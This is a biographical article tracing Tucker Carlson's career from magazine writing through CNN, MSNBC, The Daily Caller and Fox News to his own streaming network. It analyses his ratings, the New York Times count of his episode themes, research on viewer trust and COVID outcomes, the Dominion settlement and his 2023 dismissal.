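# Tucker Carlson: his career from magazines and cable news to his own network, and how AI entered his commentary

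## Magazine writer and cable debater, 1991 to 2008

Tucker Carlson (born 1969) is an American conservative commentator who began in magazines, hosted programmes on CNN, PBS, MSNBC and Fox News, and has run his own media company since 2023. In 2020 his Fox programme became the highest-rated cable news show in history, according to The New York Times' *How Tucker Carlson Stoked White Fear to Conquer Cable* (2023). Jason Zengerle, a New Yorker writer, published the biography *Hated by All the Right People* in January 2026. In Stanford University's *How Did Tucker Carlson Get This Way?*, a historian reviewing the book recommended Carlson's career as a way to see how the United States got from the free-market globalism of the 1990s to the immigration raids of the Trump years.

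### The print years

Carlson's father, Dick Carlson, was a television newsman in San Diego who later directed Voice of America, the U.S. government's overseas broadcaster. After college, Carlson applied to the Central Intelligence Agency, which turned him down. His father suggested journalism instead, saying "they'll take anybody".

Carlson's first job, in the early 1990s, was as a fact-checker at Policy Review, a conservative policy journal then published by the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank. It was a paid internship that his father-in-law arranged, according to Washington Monthly's *Tucker Carlson's Long Strange Trip* (2026). Carlson told Lyz Lenz, for CJR's *The mystery of Tucker Carlson* (2018), that he ended up at the magazine "because the standards are so low". His editor remembered him as a hard-working "shoe-leather reporter". Carlson also wrote for the journal, including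 an article in which he traced the decline of Dunbar High School, a historically black school in Washington, to the desegregation of the city's schools.

He then moved to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a daily newspaper in Little Rock, to write opinion pieces under Paul Greenberg, a Pulitzer Prize-winning columnist. In 1995 he heard that a new political weekly, The Weekly Standard, was starting in Washington, and he sought a job there. Edited by William Kristol, Fred Barnes and John Podhoretz, it became the leading magazine of the neoconservatives, the wing of the right that wanted the United States to use its power actively abroad. Carlson feared that people would write him off as a "wing nut" if he went to The American Spectator, another conservative magazine.

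Podhoretz was delighted with the first article Carlson turned in. "This kid was born knowing how to write a magazine article," he said, according to Zengerle's book, as quoted in Quillette's *The Many Faces of Tucker Carlson* (2026). Carlson specialised in mocking profiles, and some of his targets were on his own side. In a 1997 article for The New Republic, a liberal magazine, he described Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner and a powerful Republican, as a "cash-addled, morally malleable lobbyist" who sold access to politicians. A year earlier he had mocked James Carville, the Democratic strategist, for getting rich on a populist message, listing the fine wines, the plush bath towels and the dinners at The Palm, an expensive Washington restaurant where Carlson was also a regular.

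### Bush in Talk, Sharpton in Esquire

Carlson made his name nationally with a 1999 profile of George W. Bush in Talk, a short-lived magazine that Tina Brown edited. Bush was then governor of Texas and running for the Republican presidential nomination. Carlson quoted him swearing freely. More damagingly, he asked Bush about Karla Faye Tucker, a convicted murderer who had become a devout Christian. Bush had declined to delay her execution, though Time recounted that religious leaders from the evangelist Pat Robertson to the Pope had pleaded for her life.

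Talking Points Memo's *A telling foreshadowing?* reproduces the key passage as the columnist George Will quoted it that August. Carlson asked Bush whether he had met any of the people who came to Texas to protest. Bush said no, but that he had watched Larry King interview Karla Faye Tucker and ask her what she would say to the governor. Carlson asked what she had answered, and described Bush's response: "'Please,' Bush whimpers, his lips pursed in mock desperation, 'don't kill me.'"

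Bush replied that Carlson was "a good reporter" who had misunderstood how seriously he took the death penalty. Karen Hughes, his communications director, called the report "a total misread". Carlson answered, "I took it down as he said it." In their replies, Bush and Hughes disputed the tone Carlson described but not the words he quoted, although Lenz writes that Hughes denied his version of events altogether. Carlson said in 2003 that Hughes had also told him she had never heard Bush use a profanity. Salon's *First time for everything* (2006) sets that claim beside several of Bush's better-known profanities.

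Democrats enjoyed the piece, and the party consultant Bob Shrum called it "vivid". Some Republicans criticized Bush harshly. Gary Bauer, a rival for the nomination, called the remarks about Karla Faye Tucker "inappropriate, disgusting and profoundly disturbing". West Side Spirit's *Is Bush Just a Swaggering Preppy Pig?* reported that conservatives in Washington expected real harm to the campaign, and that the swearing worried them less than Bush's admission that he did not know whether abortions in Texas had risen or fallen since he took office. Carlson had instead expected people to criticize him for writing a puff piece, and his wife had warned him that readers would think he was angling for a job with Bush.

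Carlson went on to write columns for New York magazine and Reader's Digest and features for Esquire. While he was reporting on the Taliban for New York in October 2001, his plane crashed on landing in Dubai. For *Hired Guns* (Carlson, 2004), an Esquire report on private security contractors in Iraq, he drove over the border from Kuwait with the contractors, and they stopped a hundred yards in to collect weapons.

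Carlson's most admired magazine article came from a failed peace mission he joined in July 2003. Al Sharpton, a civil rights activist then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, set out for Liberia, where a civil war had reached the capital, Monrovia. Besides Carlson, his party included the Princeton scholar Cornel West, a Nation of Islam official, and an archbishop from a San Francisco church devoted to the saxophonist John Coltrane. They never reached Liberia, although accounts of the article usually say they did. According to The Hill's *Sharpton Returns To US On Struggling African Airline* (2003), Sharpton tried to charter a flight to Monrovia, but pilots refused because of the mortar fire, so he settled for talks in Accra, Ghana, with representatives of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor.

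Esquire ran the story as "The League of Extraordinary Gentlemen". Much of it is character comedy. When Carlson told the archbishop, Franzo King, that he thought someone was a phony, King pulled Carlson's ear to his lips and whispered, "Is a tree phony because it loses its leaves in winter?" But Carlson also used the trip to argue about race. He wrote that he had always been confused by the notion that he bore responsibility for dead people who shared his skin colour, and that he felt no closer to nineteenth-century slave owners than to "bus drivers in Helsinki". Lenz hears in this the argument Carlson would make to Fox viewers fifteen years later. The resemblance is plain enough, though in Esquire the argument came inside a reported story about people whose company he appeared to enjoy. The article was nominated for a National Magazine Award, and Carlson told Lenz that he could not imagine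 "a less coveted accolade".

### Into television

By then print was no longer his main job. Cable news channels had whole days to fill, and commentators cost much less than reporters. Carlson was quick and funny, had an opinion on everything, and wore a bow tie that viewers remembered. Zengerle gave another reason for the move in an interview with NPR's Terry Gross, which WYSU published as *How did Tucker Carlson become one of the far right's most influential* (2026). He said Carlson would labour over a magazine story and get a small response, then make an offhand remark on television and get a call about it from a cabinet member. Friends such as the writers David Brooks and Christopher Hitchens advised him to keep his day job.

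Carlson described his television career in a memoir, *Politicians, Partisans, and Parasites* (2003). The story begins in the mid-1990s, when he was carrying a take-out hot dog back to his desk and the receptionist asked what he knew about the O.J. Simpson murder trial. He knew "just about nothing", but a booker for the CBS programme *48 Hours* needed an expert that night and everyone else was at lunch, so he went on. He presents television as a trade that almost anyone can stumble into. He chose as an epigraph Larry King's advice, "The trick is to care, but not too much." He wrote that the success of Bill O'Reilly, then the biggest star at Fox, rested on viewers believing O'Reilly was who he claimed to be, and that "if he ever gets caught out of character, it's over."

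CNN first tried Carlson in 2000, pairing him as the conservative with the liberal Bill Press to comment on the vice-presidential debate. The network gave them a late-night talk show, *The Spin Room*, which it moved from 1 a.m. to 11 p.m., then 11:30 p.m., then 10:30 p.m. CNN cancelled the show in 2001, after less than six months, because of low ratings. In his memoir, Carlson blames a producer he calls "Don".

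That same year he joined *Crossfire*, the programme that had set the pattern for cable debate since 1982. Carlson and the columnist Robert Novak took turns hosting from the right, and Carville and Paul Begala, another former Clinton adviser, took turns from the left. The transcript of one episode, CNN's *Jon Stewart's America* (2004), shows the format. The hosts opened with a "Political Alert", in which each read out a short item against the other's party and the other replied until a bell rang. Usually two guests followed, one from each side, and the hosts questioned them between commercial breaks. Begala said the idea was to have both sides on and let them "fight it out". The programme lasted half an hour and had a live audience at George Washington University.

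A host on such a programme has to argue for his side whatever he thinks that day, and Carlson does so in the same transcript. Begala asked why anyone should trust Bush's promise not to bring back the military draft when Bush had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Carlson, who had by then publicly regretted supporting the war, replied that a draft would be for Congress to decide. When a viewer complained that he was less subtle on screen than in print, Carlson agreed, saying that *Crossfire* existed "to highlight clear arguments" and that television "isn't conducive to nuance".

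From June 2004, Carlson also hosted *Tucker Carlson: Unfiltered*, a calmer weekly public affairs programme on PBS, the public broadcaster. Critics saw it as part of an effort to move PBS to the right. He left after about a year, although money for another season was available.

### Jon Stewart and the end of Crossfire

Jon Stewart, host of the satirical *Daily Show* on Comedy Central, came on *Crossfire* on October 15, 2004, less than three weeks before the presidential election. He had a book to promote but barely mentioned it, and asked the hosts to "stop hurting America". Begala took this to mean that they were too rough on politicians. Stewart replied that they helped politicians by staging a fight between two sets of talking points, which served the parties' strategies and left the public with nothing. When Begala protested that *Crossfire* was a debate show, Stewart said that he would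 love to see a debate show, and compared what they did to professional wrestling.

Carlson replied by accusing Stewart of hypocrisy. John Kerry, the Democratic nominee, would not come on *Crossfire* but had gone on *The Daily Show*, where Stewart asked him how he was holding up. Carlson wanted to know why Stewart had not asked him a real question. Stewart answered that he was a comedian whose programme followed "puppets making crank phone calls", and that a news network should not look to Comedy Central for its standards. Carlson told him that his lectures were boring and asked him to be funny. Stewart said, "I'm not going to be your monkey," and later called Carlson a dick.

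Carlson's point about Kerry was fair, and being a comedian is a weak excuse for someone interviewing a presidential nominee. But the point didn't answer the complaint about *Crossfire*. Zengerle, who calls the episode a humiliation, told Gross that the hosts saw their quarrels as play-acting, "like professional wrestling in some ways", and that everyone went out for a steak and a drink afterward. That is close to conceding Stewart's case. Stewart stayed for more than an hour after the broadcast to keep talking, and Carlson called his criticism "heartfelt". But in 2018 Carlson told Lenz that he "never understood what the argument was".

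On January 5, 2005, Jonathan Klein, who had taken over CNN's American network in late November, told Carlson that CNN would not offer him a new contract. CBS News' *'Crossfire' Takes A Bullet* reported Klein's explanation that Carlson wanted his own night-time show and CNN had none to give him. Klein also announced that he would fold *Crossfire* into other programming, and said that he came down "more firmly in the Jon Stewart camp". Carlson, however, told The New York Times that he had quit the programme in April 2004 and agreed to stay until his contract ran out. He later said he left because he disliked the partisanship and found the conversation "kind of pointless".

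The two accounts can both be true. Carlson could have given notice on *Crossfire* without leaving CNN, and in the last week of December Klein was still trying him in another role, as a fill-in for the newscaster Aaron Brown. If Carlson did resign in April, six months before the broadcast, Stewart cannot have driven him out. *One in the bag for Jon Stewart* (Farrell, 2005) quotes a news report in which Klein said he would have dropped *Crossfire* whether or not Carlson wanted to stay.

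Begala and Stewart disagree about whether Stewart killed the programme. Begala thought Stewart came to destroy it and succeeded. Stewart says in Cracked's *Jon Stewart Claims That He Wasn’t Responsible For the Cancelation of 'Crossfire'* that its ratings were bad and his visit gave executives a convenient excuse. The evidence supports Stewart's account. CNN had already moved *Crossfire* from prime time to the afternoon in 2002, and its average weekday audience of 447,000 had fallen 21 percent in a year. The bad feeling between Klein and Carlson lasted until at least 2018, when Klein called the cancellation one of his best decisions and Carlson called Klein "a small and dishonest person".

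### MSNBC

Carlson had a new job within weeks. His MSNBC programme, *The Situation with Tucker Carlson*, began on June 13, 2005. He promised that guests would never debate each other on it, because that was "a worn-out format". They argued with him instead. A panel, whose early members included the liberal radio host Rachel Maddow, disputed the day's stories with him. In a segment called "The Outsider", the sports broadcaster Max Kellerman argued against Carlson's positions, whether or not he disagreed with them.

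MSNBC never found the right time slot for the programme, which started at nine in the evening, moved to eleven after two months, and ended up at six. In July 2006 the network shortened the title to *Tucker*, and at around the same time Carlson gave up the bow tie. MSNBC cancelled the programme in March 2008 because of low ratings and kept him on as a campaign correspondent for that year's election.

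Carlson said that the network had changed and "didn't have a role for me". MSNBC's evenings were moving left in these years, and two of his old time slots eventually went to liberals, six o'clock to Ed Schultz and nine o'clock to Maddow. But his immediate replacement was an election programme with David Gregory, an NBC News reporter. A larger audience might have kept Carlson on the air for a while longer.

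### Opinions he later dropped

In November 1999 Donald Trump was considering running for president with the Reform Party, a small third party. In an exchange with Carlson in the online magazine Slate, Evan Smith called Trump the most repulsive person on the planet. Carlson congratulated Smith on the sentence's accuracy and added, as quoted by Uproxx, that Trump was "the sort of person I want to keep kicking once he's down". He also called Trump "interesting". Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson’s 1999 Comments About Donald Trump Say A Lot* treats that word as the more revealing part of his judgment. Carlson later became one of Trump's most important supporters in the media, then broke with him in 2026.

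Carlson changed his mind about the Iraq war early and publicly. He backed the 2003 invasion, as did his colleagues at The Weekly Standard. He defended the war on *Crossfire* while privately doubting it, according to Zengerle's biography and Salon's *How Jon Stewart created Tucker Carlson* (2026), which repeats the detail. In 2004 he called the war a "nightmare and disaster" and said, "I'm ashamed that I went against my own instincts in supporting it." The Nation's *Press Watch* collected his words alongside the regrets of other hawks, some of whom complained about the Bush administration's incompetence. Carlson blamed his own judgement and began to doubt the people he had trusted, including Kristol. In 2006 he said on MSNBC that his trust in Bush "evaporated after no WMD were found", according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Tucker Carlson* (2006).

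The reversal led Carlson to reconsider Pat Buchanan, a former *Crossfire* host who had opposed the war from the right and wanted the country to stay out of foreign conflicts. Carlson had attacked Buchanan as an antisemite in 1999. He phoned to apologise, and Buchanan became a regular guest on *Tucker*.

His economic views lasted longer. Raw Story's *'No idea how evil': Tucker Carlson's counterpart recalls their forgotten C-SPAN segment* describes him arguing for smaller government and lower taxes, in a soft and halting voice, on the cable channel C-SPAN in December 1995. Ten years later, on leaving PBS, he called public broadcasting one of the "least bad" uses of government money but still "problematic". In December 2007, three months before MSNBC cancelled his programme, he was in Nevada covering the presidential campaign of Ron Paul, the libertarian congressman from Texas, for The New Republic.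 The economic populism viewers now know him for came later, at Fox.

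## The Daily Caller and Fox News, 2009 to April 2023

After MSNBC cancelled *Tucker* in March 2008, Carlson went more than eight years without an evening programme of his own. In that time he built a website, The Daily Caller, and worked his way up at Fox News, which hired him as a contributor in May 2009.

### The Daily Caller

A New Republic profile recounts a speech Carlson gave in early 2009 to the Conservative Political Action Conference, the American right's main annual gathering. He said conservative news ventures kept failing because they had "refused to put accuracy first", and he cited The New York Times as a liberal paper that still "cares about whether they spell people's names right".

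Carlson launched The Daily Caller on January 11, 2010, with Neil Patel, his college roommate and a former aide to Vice President Dick Cheney. Patel later became its publisher, and the two sometimes wrote opinion pieces together. Foster Friess, an investor and major Republican donor, provided $3 million, which paid for a reporting staff of 21 in Washington. Reviewers called the site a conservative answer to The Huffington Post, but Carlson told readers that it would not be right-wing. He said its purpose was "breaking stories of importance" and added, "We're not enforcing any kind of ideological orthodoxy on anyone."

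Within weeks the site had a place in the White House press pool, the rotating group of reporters who follow the president on behalf of the rest of the press corps. By late 2012 it had quadrupled its audience and was making a profit, and it had never paid to advertise itself.

The Daily Caller's first big story came in June 2010 from JournoList, a private email forum that the liberal writer Ezra Klein had started in 2007 for several hundred journalists, academics and policy experts. Conservatives could not join. Carlson had asked for access in May. Klein refused but offered to set up a bipartisan list with him, and Carlson declined. Daily Caller employees then impersonated an editor of the Arkansas Times to get in. The site published emails which, according to Carlson, showed members working out "the most effective talking points" to help elect Barack Obama. The emails also included hostile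 remarks about conservatives by Dave Weigel, a Washington Post reporter who covered the right, and Weigel resigned. The emails were real and newsworthy, though talk among members of a forum is weak evidence of an organised campaign.

The Daily Caller's 2012 series on Media Matters, the liberal group that monitors conservative media, had less evidence behind it. Carlson shared the byline. The series made personal allegations about the group's founder, David Brock, based on unnamed friends of his and unnamed "current and former" employees. Jack Shafer, the media critic at Reuters, who had never thought much of Media Matters, still called the series "bad journalism and lame propaganda" and complained of its conjecture and "anonymously sourced crap".

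Other stories fell well short of the standard Carlson had set in his speech. In 2011 the site reported that the Environmental Protection Agency, which then employed 17,000 people, was on course to hire 230,000 to regulate greenhouse gases. The 230,000 figure came from a legal brief that estimated the staff needed to regulate every source above the limit in the statute. In November 2012, five days before Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey stood for re-election, the site ran interviews with two women who said he had paid them for sex. ABC News had also interviewed them but decided not to publish. One of the women later said that someone had paid her to make the accusation and that she had never met Menendez.

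By 2015 Carlson's two jobs were in conflict. The columnist Mickey Kaus quit after Carlson refused to run a column criticizing Fox's immigration coverage, because Carlson worked for Fox. Carlson stepped down as editor in 2016, when Fox gave him a nightly programme. In June 2020 he sold his one-third stake to Patel for an undisclosed sum, saying "I wasn't adding anything."

### From contributor to prime time

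In his early years at Fox, Carlson joined panels on the evening news programme and a late-night satire show, and filled in for Sean Hannity, one of the network's main opinion hosts. In April 2013 he became a co-host of the weekend edition of *Fox & Friends*, the morning show. Roger Ailes, who ran the network, had told him that Fox was his last chance in television.

His promotion followed a run of departures. Ailes resigned in 2016 after a former anchor sued him for sexual harassment. Greta Van Susteren then left her 7 p.m. programme, and the Murdoch family, who controlled Fox and liked Carlson, gave him the hour. *Tucker Carlson Tonight* began on November 14, 2016, six days after Donald Trump won the presidency. Fox moved it to 9 p.m. in January 2017, when Megyn Kelly left, and to 8 p.m. in April, when it dropped Bill O'Reilly over allegations of sexual misconduct.

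At first the programme relied on arguments with liberal guests and on light items, such as a "Campus Craziness" segment about universities. Its producers later began studying ratings minute by minute, and from 2019 the opening monologue grew longer. Carlson wrote it himself each morning and sent his staff of about two dozen a memo with the lead story and the guests he wanted. He generally defended Trump's platform more than he defended Trump, whom he criticized for failing to extend the border wall and for killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020.

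| Period | Audience | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2016 (premiere) | 3.7 million | Fox's largest of the year in that time slot |
| October 2018 | 3.2 million a night | Second in prime-time cable news, behind *Hannity* |
| January 2019 | 2.8 million a night | Third |
| April to June 2020 | 4.33 million a night | Highest quarterly average in cable news history |
| October 2020 | 5.3 million a night | Highest monthly average up to then |

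In an interview published in July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard*, Carlson said that Fox had fired him even though he had "the highest-rated show in the history of Fox". The programme's 2020 ratings support his claim, because they were records for all of cable news, including Fox. But 2020 was a pandemic and election year, and the programme was not always the most watched. *Hannity* was ahead of it in 2018. Nawaz, Loffman and Evans reported in PBS's *Tucker Carlson's influence and his increasingly extreme views* that it was the most-watched cable news show of 2021. In the first months of 2022, it was a close second to Fox's *The Five*. By April 2023 it was averaging about 3.3 million viewers.

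### The ruling class

Carlson set out the programme's main argument in *Ship of Fools*, which appeared in October 2018 and reached number one on The New York Times's bestseller list. The title comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which a ship stands for the state. In Carlson's version, an incompetent crew has seized the ship and ignores the complaints of its passengers, who are ordinary Americans. The crew includes Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Nancy Pelosi, but also the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Lindsey Graham, and William Kristol, Carlson's old editor at The Weekly Standard. Carlson blames technology billionaires such as Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg for wrecking the middle class.

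He said the book answered one question, why Trump got elected, and its answer is that voters wanted to punish the people in charge. Carlson calls Trump "vulgar and ignorant" and also "a throbbing middle finger in the face of America's ruling class". Trump congratulated him on the book's success.

Carlson had been a small-government conservative in the 1990s and had followed Ron Paul around Nevada as a reporter, but he now supported protectionism and wrote that he had come round to some of Pat Buchanan's views. In January 2019 he told viewers that market capitalism was a tool and that only a fool would worship it. He had already said he would keep self-driving trucks off the roads to protect drivers' jobs. Park MacDougald, writing in New York magazine that year, called him a "Middle American radical", someone who combines populist economics and hostility to corporate power with hardline positions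 on nationalism, race and immigration.

On television, Carlson often talked about immigration instead of economics. He blamed a "ruling class" for lax borders, urban crime and falling birthrates among the native-born, according to The New York Times' *How Tucker Carlson Reshaped Fox News*. In one early segment, he said Romani refugees had left the streets of a Pennsylvania town covered in human feces. Local officials eventually documented one case, involving a child who had not made it home in time.

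### The Times's count of 1,150 episodes

The refugee story was a single segment. To find out what the programme said regularly, The New York Times assigned nine staff members to watch or read transcripts of 1,150 episodes (the count in TheBlaze's *Tucker Carlson laughs off New York Times hit pieces*). The episodes ran from the premiere to the end of December 2021, according to Scripps' prize citation, *The New York Times, 2023* (2023). For each one, the staff sorted Carlson's claims by theme and timed them. They also timed his uninterrupted monologues and noted whether each guest agreed with him, as Online Journalism Awards' *Inside the Apocalyptic Worldview of Tucker Carlson Tonight* explains.

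The newspaper published the results in April 2022. First Draft's *The NYT’s Tucker Trilogy* (2022), a blogger's summary, lists the main counts. A plot by the ruling class came up in more than 800 episodes, about 70 percent of the total. Discrimination against white people or men, or denials of discrimination against Black people, came up in more than 600, and changing gender roles and falling birthrates came up in more than 200.

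The count that drew the most attention was the more than 400 episodes that discussed the "great replacement", the theory that elites are using immigration to displace the existing population. White nationalists had promoted the theory for years, and gunmen in several mass shootings had cited harsher versions of it. In April 2021, Carlson said on air that Democrats were bringing in "more obedient voters from the third world" to replace the current electorate. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called on Fox to fire him, according to The Press Democrat's *This is your brain on Tucker Carlson*.

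Carlson answered that he was talking about voting rights, not race. He condemned the shootings and laughed off the Times series. His defence has some merit, because immigration does change an electorate over time and anyone may object to that. The conspiracy theory is the claim that a party planned the change to get rid of its existing voters. Carlson made that claim, and he sometimes brought race into it. In a clip that Michigan Public (2022) broadcast, he described "the replacement of legacy Americans with more obedient people from faraway countries". The New York Times found that the phrase "legacy Americans" had appeared almost exclusively in white nationalist outlets before he took it up in 2021.

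An episode counts the same whether Carlson spent thirty seconds or thirty minutes on a theme, and the coders had to judge what amounted to an allusion. But even if they wrongly counted a quarter of the replacement episodes, 300 would remain.

Some of these ideas spread beyond Fox's audience. Carlson repeatedly ran segments on the murders of white farmers in South Africa and suggested that the country's government was behind them. The false claim that the murders were a genocide had been circulating on an anonymous message board. After Carlson took it up, Trump tweeted that the United States would act (Connecticut Public, *How Tucker Carlson took fringe conspiracy theories to a mass audience*, 2023).

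### Advertisers

Opponents also tried to hurt the programme financially. In December 2018 Carlson said that immigration made the country "poorer, dirtier and more divided", and at least 20 companies withdrew their advertising. In March 2019 Media Matters published old recordings of him on a radio show, in which he called women "extremely primitive" and insulted Iraqis. Carlson refused to apologise and invited anyone who disagreed to come on his programme. His ratings rose 8 percent that week. By August, Media Matters had counted more than 70 advertisers that had left. Disney and T-Mobile also pulled their advertising in June 2020, after he attacked the Black Lives Matter movement.

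The boycotts changed who advertised on the programme but did not endanger it. Fox said the boycotting companies had only moved their money to its other shows. The average price of a thirty-second spot nearly doubled between 2018 and 2019, according to the advertising analysts SQAD. By mid-2020 the bedding maker MyPillow was supplying almost 38 percent of the programme's advertising revenue.

### What viewers take as fact

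In a 2018 episode Carlson accused Karen McDougal, a former Playboy model who said she had had an affair with Trump, of extorting him. She sued Fox News for defamation in December 2019. Fox's lawyers argued that Carlson had been giving an opinion, and in September 2020 Judge Mary Kay Vyskocil agreed and dismissed the case. She held that a viewer should know from the programme's "general tenor" that Carlson is not "stating actual facts" and is engaging in "exaggeration" and "non-literal commentary", and that a reasonable viewer would therefore treat what he says with some skepticism. MSNBC won a case about Rachel Maddow with the same defence.

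The ruling concerned what a reasonable viewer ought to understand, but the skeptical viewer the judge described does not seem to be typical. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) tested which programmes viewers choose when they need a fact. In December 2020 the economists recruited 500 Republicans who watched Fox and 500 Democrats who watched MSNBC. Before guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date, each participant could choose one of four clips from their own network, two from news programmes and two from opinion programmes. A guess within 5 percent of the true figure won a gift card. About 75 percent of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, although the news programmes were more likely to have covered the statistics. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Some people may have picked the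 clip they expected to enjoy, but 70 percent of the Fox viewers also said that an opinion programme would be at least as informative.

The same paper examines whether this trust had consequences in the first weeks of COVID-19. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* ran back to back, and the researchers found the shows' 2019 transcripts unusually alike in subjects and treatment. The hosts then split over the virus. Carlson gave it much of his programme on January 28, 2020, and kept warning about it through February. Hannity barely mentioned it that month and afterwards accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March, he too was treating it as serious.

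On April 3 the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox. Carlson's viewers began taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often, three to four days earlier than viewers of other Fox programmes, while Hannity's began four to five days later. The dates come from respondents' memories, and cautious people may have preferred Carlson to begin with.

To avoid that problem, Bursztyn and colleagues studied deaths by county. They first compared counties by how much higher *Hannity*'s ratings were than Carlson's, adjusting for age, income, politics, health care and Fox's overall popularity. Where Hannity's lead was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between counties), deaths were 4 percent higher by March 28 and 9 percent higher by April 11.

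Their second method looked for differences in viewing unrelated to viewers' taste in hosts. In some places, more people have the television on when *Hannity* airs, and where Fox is also popular, more of them watch *Hannity*. The researchers measured how many households were watching other channels during *Hannity* and how popular Fox was at other hours, then used the combination to predict *Hannity*'s lead. By this method, a one-standard-deviation larger lead meant 26 percent more deaths by March 28 and 38 percent more by April 4.

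Both methods find an effect in the same direction, and the timing is consistent with it. The gap in coverage came first, followed by gaps in precautions, cases and then deaths. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the two estimates for March 28 differ more than sixfold. The second method also assumes that the viewing habits it uses did not shift people to or from other Fox programmes in ways that affected the results. The comparison covers only two hosts over a short period. It supports crediting Carlson with an early and unpopular warning, but does not cover the conspiracy theories about COVID-19 that he later promoted.

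### The Dominion case

Fox's opinion defence failed in its next big defamation case. After Trump lost the 2020 election, several Fox programmes broadcast claims that Dominion Voting Systems machines had switched votes to Joe Biden. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion in March 2021. Its complaint included one Carlson broadcast, a January 2021 interview with Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow.

In a survey of 13,744 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that Fox viewers who regularly watched its opinion shows were 19 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe the story about the machines. This is a correlation, and people who already believed the story may have sought out those shows.

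Carlson did not believe the election fraud claims made by Trump's lawyer Sidney Powell. In November 2020 he texted Laura Ingraham, another Fox host, "Sidney Powell is lying by the way. I caught her. It's insane." He also told his viewers that month that Powell had never produced any evidence, which few other Fox hosts were willing to do. But when the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich corrected Trump's claims about Dominion on Twitter, Carlson texted Hannity, "Please get her fired," and complained that Fox's stock price was down. Dominion's court filings made these messages public in February 2023.

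On March 31 Judge Eric Davis ruled it "crystal clear" that none of the statements about Dominion were true, and that Fox could not defend them as pure opinion. He left it to a jury to decide whether Fox had acted with "actual malice", meaning it knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored the truth.

### April 2023

Jury selection began on April 13. On April 16, the night before the trial was due to open, Davis announced a one-day delay, reportedly to give the two sides time to settle. On April 18, with the jury seated, he told the court that the two sides had settled. Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million and acknowledged his ruling that the claims were false, but it did not have to apologise.

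Carlson stayed on the air that week and broadcast an interview with Elon Musk about AI. On Friday, April 21, he ended the programme by telling viewers he would "be back on Monday". On Monday morning, April 24, Fox dismissed him and his executive producer, Justin Wells. Fox said publicly that it and Carlson had "agreed to part ways". That evening 2.6 million people watched a substitute host, 21 percent below Carlson's average, and by Wednesday the audience had fallen by about half.

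Fox gave no reason for the decision, and newspapers disagreed about who had made it. The Los Angeles Times named Rupert Murdoch, while The Washington Post named his son Lachlan and Suzanne Scott, the network's chief executive.

Carlson's private messages are the best-documented explanation for his dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported that Fox dismissed him over messages in which he insulted its management in vulgar terms. In May The New York Times published another message, from January 7, 2021, about a video of three Trump supporters beating a left-wing protester. Carlson called the attack dishonorable and added, "It's not how white men fight." He then reproached himself for having wanted them to hurt the man. The message alarmed Fox executives, and less than a week before the dismissal the company hired the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to investigate. The messages are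 real, but only unnamed sources connect them to the dismissal.

The Los Angeles Times pointed instead to a lawsuit by Abby Grossberg, a former producer on the programme. In March 2023 she had alleged that its staff worked in a misogynistic and antisemitic atmosphere. The dismissal of Wells on the same morning fits this account, since Wells ran the workplace she had complained about. Her allegations were still untested, however.

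The same newspaper reported that Carlson's coverage of the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, about which he had promoted conspiracy theories, was also a factor in his dismissal. This explanation has the least support, because he had been making such programmes for two years and no published document connects them to the dismissal.

Carlson says Dominion demanded his removal as part of the settlement. The idea is understandable, since Fox dismissed him six days after settling, but both companies denied it, and none of the terms they announced concerned him. Some months after the dismissal, Carlson told the comedian Russell Brand that Fox had never given him a reason.

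## An independent company, since April 2023

Fox took Carlson off the air in April 2023 but did not release him from his contract, which ran past the 2024 presidential election. On May 9 he announced that he would bring a version of his programme to Twitter, which Elon Musk owned and renamed X that July. Fortune (2023) repeated a report that he was giving up at least $25 million from Fox to break his noncompete clause.

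The first episode, which appeared on June 6, was a ten-minute monologue in which Carlson argued that Ukraine had probably blown up the Kakhovka dam, which had burst that morning. The next day, Fox's lawyers wrote to Carlson's that he had breached his contract, which gave the network exclusive rights to his services on the internet as well as on television. Carlson's lawyer, Bryan Freedman, replied that Fox wanted to take away Carlson's right to speak freely. In May, Carlson's side had argued that Fox broke the contract first, partly by leaking his private messages. That was the better argument, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and does not release anyone from a private contract. Carlson kept posting throughout the dispute, which was still going on in October and which no court ever settled.

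On August 23 he released an interview with Trump just before Fox broadcast the first Republican primary debate, which Trump had skipped. X showed more than 200 million views for the interview, while the debate drew about 12.8 million viewers. Comparing these figures overstates Carlson's relative audience, because X counted a view whenever the post appeared on someone's screen, even if that person never played the video. Television ratings estimate how many people are watching in an average minute.

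### Building the company

Carlson began looking for wealthy conservative investors in June 2023, according to TheWrap's *Tucker Carlson’s Media Company Raises $15 Million in Seed Round*. In October he raised $15 million, mostly from 1789 Capital, a firm the banker Omeed Malik had founded to back "anti-ESG" companies, which reject the environmental and social goals that many large investors set for businesses. Malik had backed The Daily Caller and already knew Carlson through it. He had also led the company that acquired PublicSq, an "anti-woke" online marketplace and one of Carlson's first big advertisers. PublicSq had recently signed an advertising deal with Carlson worth more than $1 million, according to Axios' *Tucker Carlson raises $15M for new media company* (2023).

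The Tucker Carlson Network (TCN), a streaming service with free and subscription programmes, launched on December 11, 2023, at $9 a month or $72 a year. Neil Patel, Carlson's partner at The Daily Caller, was chief executive, and Justin Wells, Carlson's producer at Fox, ran programming. They had planned to run the subscription service on X, but X could not build the technology fast enough, so they set up their own site and kept using X to reach non-subscribers.

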